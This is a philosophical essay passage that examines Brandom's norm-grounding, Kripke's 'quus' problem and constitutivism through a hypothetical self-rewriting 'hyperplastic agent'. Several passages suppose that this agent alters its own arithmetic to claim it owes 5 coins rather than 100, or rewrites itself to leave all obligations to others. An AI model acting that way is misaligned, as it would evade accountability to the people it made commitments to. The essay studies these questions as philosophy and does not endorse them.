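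C.B. Martin and John Heil defend dispositions against this objection. They say that something can block a disposition, so two people might give the same answers even though one is disposed to add and the other to "quadd". Mara could then be disposed to add even when tiredness interferes. Roden finds this reply very interesting but does not pursue it. Its defenders would have to say which of Mara's tendencies is the disposition and which is the interference, without relying on what she ought to answer.

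A hyperplastic agent faces a practical version of this problem. One hot afternoon, L's core reaches 84 degrees and L does nothing. That night it alters a sensor so that in future it will respond at 80. The change repairs a fault if L's aim was to stay below 80 at all times, but gives L a new aim if the old one made an exception for hot afternoons. L could inspect all its components and still not know which it has done.

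### Why sanctions face the same problem

Brandom's account relies on attitudes and sanctions instead. He accepts that animals without language came first and that language arose naturally. His account must therefore begin with creatures that punish one another, or refrain from punishing, before they have thoughts with definite content.

According to Roden, Dennett and Hattiangadi argue that Brandom's objection to regularism also defeats his own account. The ticket-taker, whose attitude is supposed to entitle people to enter, has so far opened the door only to people with green tickets. Today she opens it to a man with a green leaflet. Perhaps she mistook the leaflet for a ticket, or perhaps the rule was always that anyone with a piece of green paper may enter. Her dispositions do not determine which, because she was disposed to let him in either way.

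An inspector who fines her for letting in the wrong people would not help, because his fine, like Emma's kick to John, would fit many rules.

The inspector could settle the matter by *judging* that leaflets do not count. But Hattiangadi points out that the inspector would then already have a thought with definite content, which is what the practice was meant to explain. Brandom must describe the sanctions either so thinly that they fit many norms or so richly that they presuppose the kind of mind he is trying to explain.

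A defender of Brandom could say that a practice counts as governed by a norm if we would properly interpret it that way, or if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the facts about behaviour would. This might give the right answer about the leaflet, but Hattiangadi replies that it does not explain how creatures without thoughts could set up a practice of keeping score.

Roden adds that the defence does not say what qualifies anyone as an interpreter, a complaint Brandom himself made about Dennett. He calls the defence "unilluminating" rather than false, because we know that we interpret one another but know little about what our ability to do so depends on. We therefore cannot infer that every possible agent must share a practice like ours. If that is right, the case for bringing L into a practice of commitments fails at step 4.

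### Defences from inside the practice

Kiesselbach agrees with the critics that no description of behaviour in purely non-normative terms will single out a norm. He therefore accepts Brandom's use of normative terms and tries to show that the resulting circularity is harmless. The philosopher Gideon Rosen had compared this circularity to the useless advice that a painting is a real Vermeer if people are correct to attribute it to Vermeer.

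Kiesselbach uses paper money as a model. A dollar note has value because many people are disposed to exchange goods for it, and it is appropriate for each of them to value it because the others do. This circular dependence exists in the market itself and doesn't make the explanation circular. People can still be wrong about value, for example by thinking that a new Rolls-Royce is worth $1,000.

He adds that a theorist who studies the market is part of it. Suppose an economist says that a note is worth one loaf when everyone else thinks it is worth two. If she means it, the others will rush to buy notes from her for a loaf each. In a small market, her claim may bring the price down to one loaf, but in a large one she will become poor.

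On his account, words work the same way. A customer orders water, and the waiter brings tea and insists it is water. If the customer explains that in restaurants "water" means clear H2O, and the waiter goes along with this, she has helped to make it true between them. Likewise, when Mara says that 57 and 10 make 67, she is taking part in the mutual adjustment that makes 5 a wrong answer, and she does not have to be reporting something hidden in her earlier sums.

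Kiesselbach's account describes well what people do when they correct one another, but it does not give Roden the explanation he asked for. Kiesselbach says he is describing how such a system is structured once it is running, not how it began. He also concludes that the original question, how to explain norms in terms of facts about attitudes, was a bad one. Roden could accept all of this about human beings and still ask why L must be part of any such system.

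One of Kiesselbach's own examples suggests that an agent could exist outside any practice of commitments. He imagines a Martian who knows the location of every particle on and around the Earth. The Martian can predict what people will say about the meanings of their words, but does not know those meanings as participants do, because it cannot join in their lives. A defender of Brandom could say that the Martian learned to think in some Martian practice, but the example does not require such a practice.

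A more radical defence denies that there is a definite set of norms to explain. Brandom allows that an individual or a whole community can be mistaken about commitments, so neither's attitudes can settle what those commitments are. He writes that "there is never any final answer to what is correct". Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, concludes that there are commitments only from the perspective of someone engaged with others, and that no perspective is privileged over the rest. He compares the practice to a contest in which the competitors also dispute what counts as doing well.

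The ticket-taker's behaviour then does not have to determine a rule. The man with the leaflet can argue that he was entitled to enter, and the inspector can argue that he was not. Their reasons may be better or worse, but neither can appeal to a score that exists apart from everyone who keeps it.

Who counts as a participant is also debatable. Bricklayers do not hold bricks responsible for a crooked wall, but Fossen imagines a ritual in which people attribute beliefs to bricks. Whether the bricks are properly treated as participants depends on how one interprets the practice. So nobody could find out whether L has commitments by examining L alone. If Mara lands on the island and falls ill after L tells her that the well is clean, she can hold L to what it said. Before she came, nobody could hold L to anything, except perhaps philosophers discussing the case. This reading makes commitments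 easier to understand, but it gives little support to the claim that every agent must have them.

### What the norm-grounding problem proves

The argument from quus does not depend on the agent being strange. It applies equally to Mara's sums, Tomas's ledger and the sentences in which Roden states his objections. If it proves that H's promise has no definite content, it proves the same about every promise anyone has made, and so could not be used to contrast human beings, who have commitments, with posthumans, who might not.

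Roden does not draw this sceptical conclusion. He calls it "empirically unproblematic" that we interpret other speakers. He concludes only that Brandom has not shown that every agent must answer to norms, because Brandom has not explained what norms depend on. For all anyone has shown, L might have no commitments, but this does not establish that such an agent is possible.

Norms may also be definite enough for most purposes despite this problem. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post replying to Roden, grants that behaviour never fixes a norm completely. But a person's dispositions exclude many rules that her past behaviour fits, and other people's corrections exclude more. The post suggests that at some point enough is settled for talk of beliefs and intentions to make sense. It connects this with Brandom's later work on how judges develop the law. Each judge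 must answer to earlier decisions but also has some authority to say what law they established, and so makes the law more definite.

What is definite enough for humans may not be definite enough for a hyperplastic agent. Suppose H had bought a cart from Mara for 60 coins and a harness for 40, and promised to pay for both on day 30. It brings 5 coins. It says that 60 and 40 make 5, that it has always added this way, and that its past sums fit this claim because none of them included a number as large as 57. A human debtor who said this would be joking or cheating. People who learn to add with small numbers go on in much the same way with large ones, so the question of which rule they were following seldom comes up. But H could be sincere if it had rewritten its arithmetic on day 10.

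H still owes 100, just as it still owed coins after it started counting buttons as coins. Mara and Tomas cannot prove this to H from its past sums, but they could not have proved it to a stubborn human either, and nobody thinks a person owes less for being stubborn.

The case would be worse if H had promised loyalty, because Mara and Tomas might disagree about what loyalty requires. It would be worse still in the town of hyperplastic agents. Unstable scorekeepers there could leave nobody with definite commitments, even if the general argument from quus does not undermine ordinary commitments. Kiesselbach notes that the value of money also depends on the stability of the people who use it, including their neurons.

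### Opting out

H already takes part in a practice of commitments, so the question is whether it could leave. Constitutivist philosophers think that certain norms bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, lists several proposals for norms and aims that come with agency. Christine Korsgaard derives norms such as taking the means to one's ends, David Velleman derives the aim of understanding oneself, and Paul Katsafanas derives the aim of overcoming challenges. If agency also required answering to others for one's commitments, H could not escape that requirement without ceasing to be an agent.

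David Enoch objects that it might not matter what agency requires. Suppose that nothing counts as an agent unless it meets some requirement. Someone could say she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but does not meet the requirement, and ask why she should care about being an agent instead. Telling her that she doesn't count as an agent does not give her a reason to care.

Luca Ferrero and others reply that agency is inescapable. As Walden explains the idea, questions about how to live arise only from an agent's point of view. Someone who asks why she should be an agent is already acting as one, because she is trying to decide what to do. She may be able to stop being an agent, but she cannot treat her agency as an open question while she deliberates.

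A human being has no obvious way to become Enoch's shmagent and otherwise carry on as before. H, however, might have a way to do this, and could consider rewriting itself into something that moves about, maintains itself and brings about complicated results, but never treats anything as a reason.

H would still be using its agency to decide on the rewrite, so Ferrero's reply applies until H acts. But this does not give H a reason to stay as it is. A woman can make a good argument in French that her village should give up French. After the rewrite, Ferrero would have nobody to reply to, because the new creature would not ask why it should be an agent. It would be like a lion in Thompson's paper, which does nothing wrong when it kills another lion's cubs, because no moral norm binds it.

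So the power to rewrite oneself makes remaining an agent a real choice, but it doesn't answer Enoch's question of what reason there is to care about being an agent. One can ask that whether or not anybody is able to stop being one. Having no answer does have different consequences for H, because a human who finds no reason to remain an agent will generally remain one anyway, whereas H could stop.

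H might not know how to become a shmagent. A shmagent differs from an agent in how it relates to reasons, and Roden doubts that H could infer such a difference from a physical plan. H could be sure of leaving the practice only by making a very large change, such as removing everything it uses to understand what others say. A smaller change might make it worse at arguing but leave it as much an agent as before.

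By definition, a hyperplastic agent keeps its agency through its rewrites, but only in Roden's thin sense, so the definition doesn't rule out its becoming a shmagent. Walden describes a common complaint that constitutivists rely on a thin, generic notion of agency when they argue that nobody can escape it, and then on a richer, optional kind when they derive norms from it. H could rewrite its body to keep the thin kind and delete the richer one. Samuel reports something close to a consensus that no substantive norms follow from a notion of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial.

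Samuel himself proposes that agency is social and consists in agents recognising one another. This would tie H to Mara much more closely than an aim of self-understanding could. But it makes an inescapable kind of agency harder to find, since L has never recognised anyone and H might stop recognising others.

Elijah Millgram doubts that agency has a fixed nature. As Walden reports, Millgram compares ways of organising action to styles of computer programming. Somebody who thought that programs must by their nature be written in COBOL, an old business language, would misunderstand what a program is. Programmers invent new styles to solve problems, and Millgram suggests asking what different ways of organising action are good for. Walden thinks that the nature of agency is permanently open to dispute, as the nature of art is. On either view, H cannot use the definition of an agent to settle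 whether to go on answering to others.

H can ask what it would lose by leaving the practice. Thompson points out that anyone who asserts that the cat is on the mat lets other speakers hold her to what follows from it. If H left, it could still put coins on the baker's counter and take a loaf, provided the baker had learned to expect this. It could not buy bread on credit, or tell him that yesterday's loaf was stale and have him take its word for it. It would also leave behind the promise it made on day 0. On Brandom's account, Mara could still collect her 100 coins from H's purse, but she could no longer explain to H what they were for.
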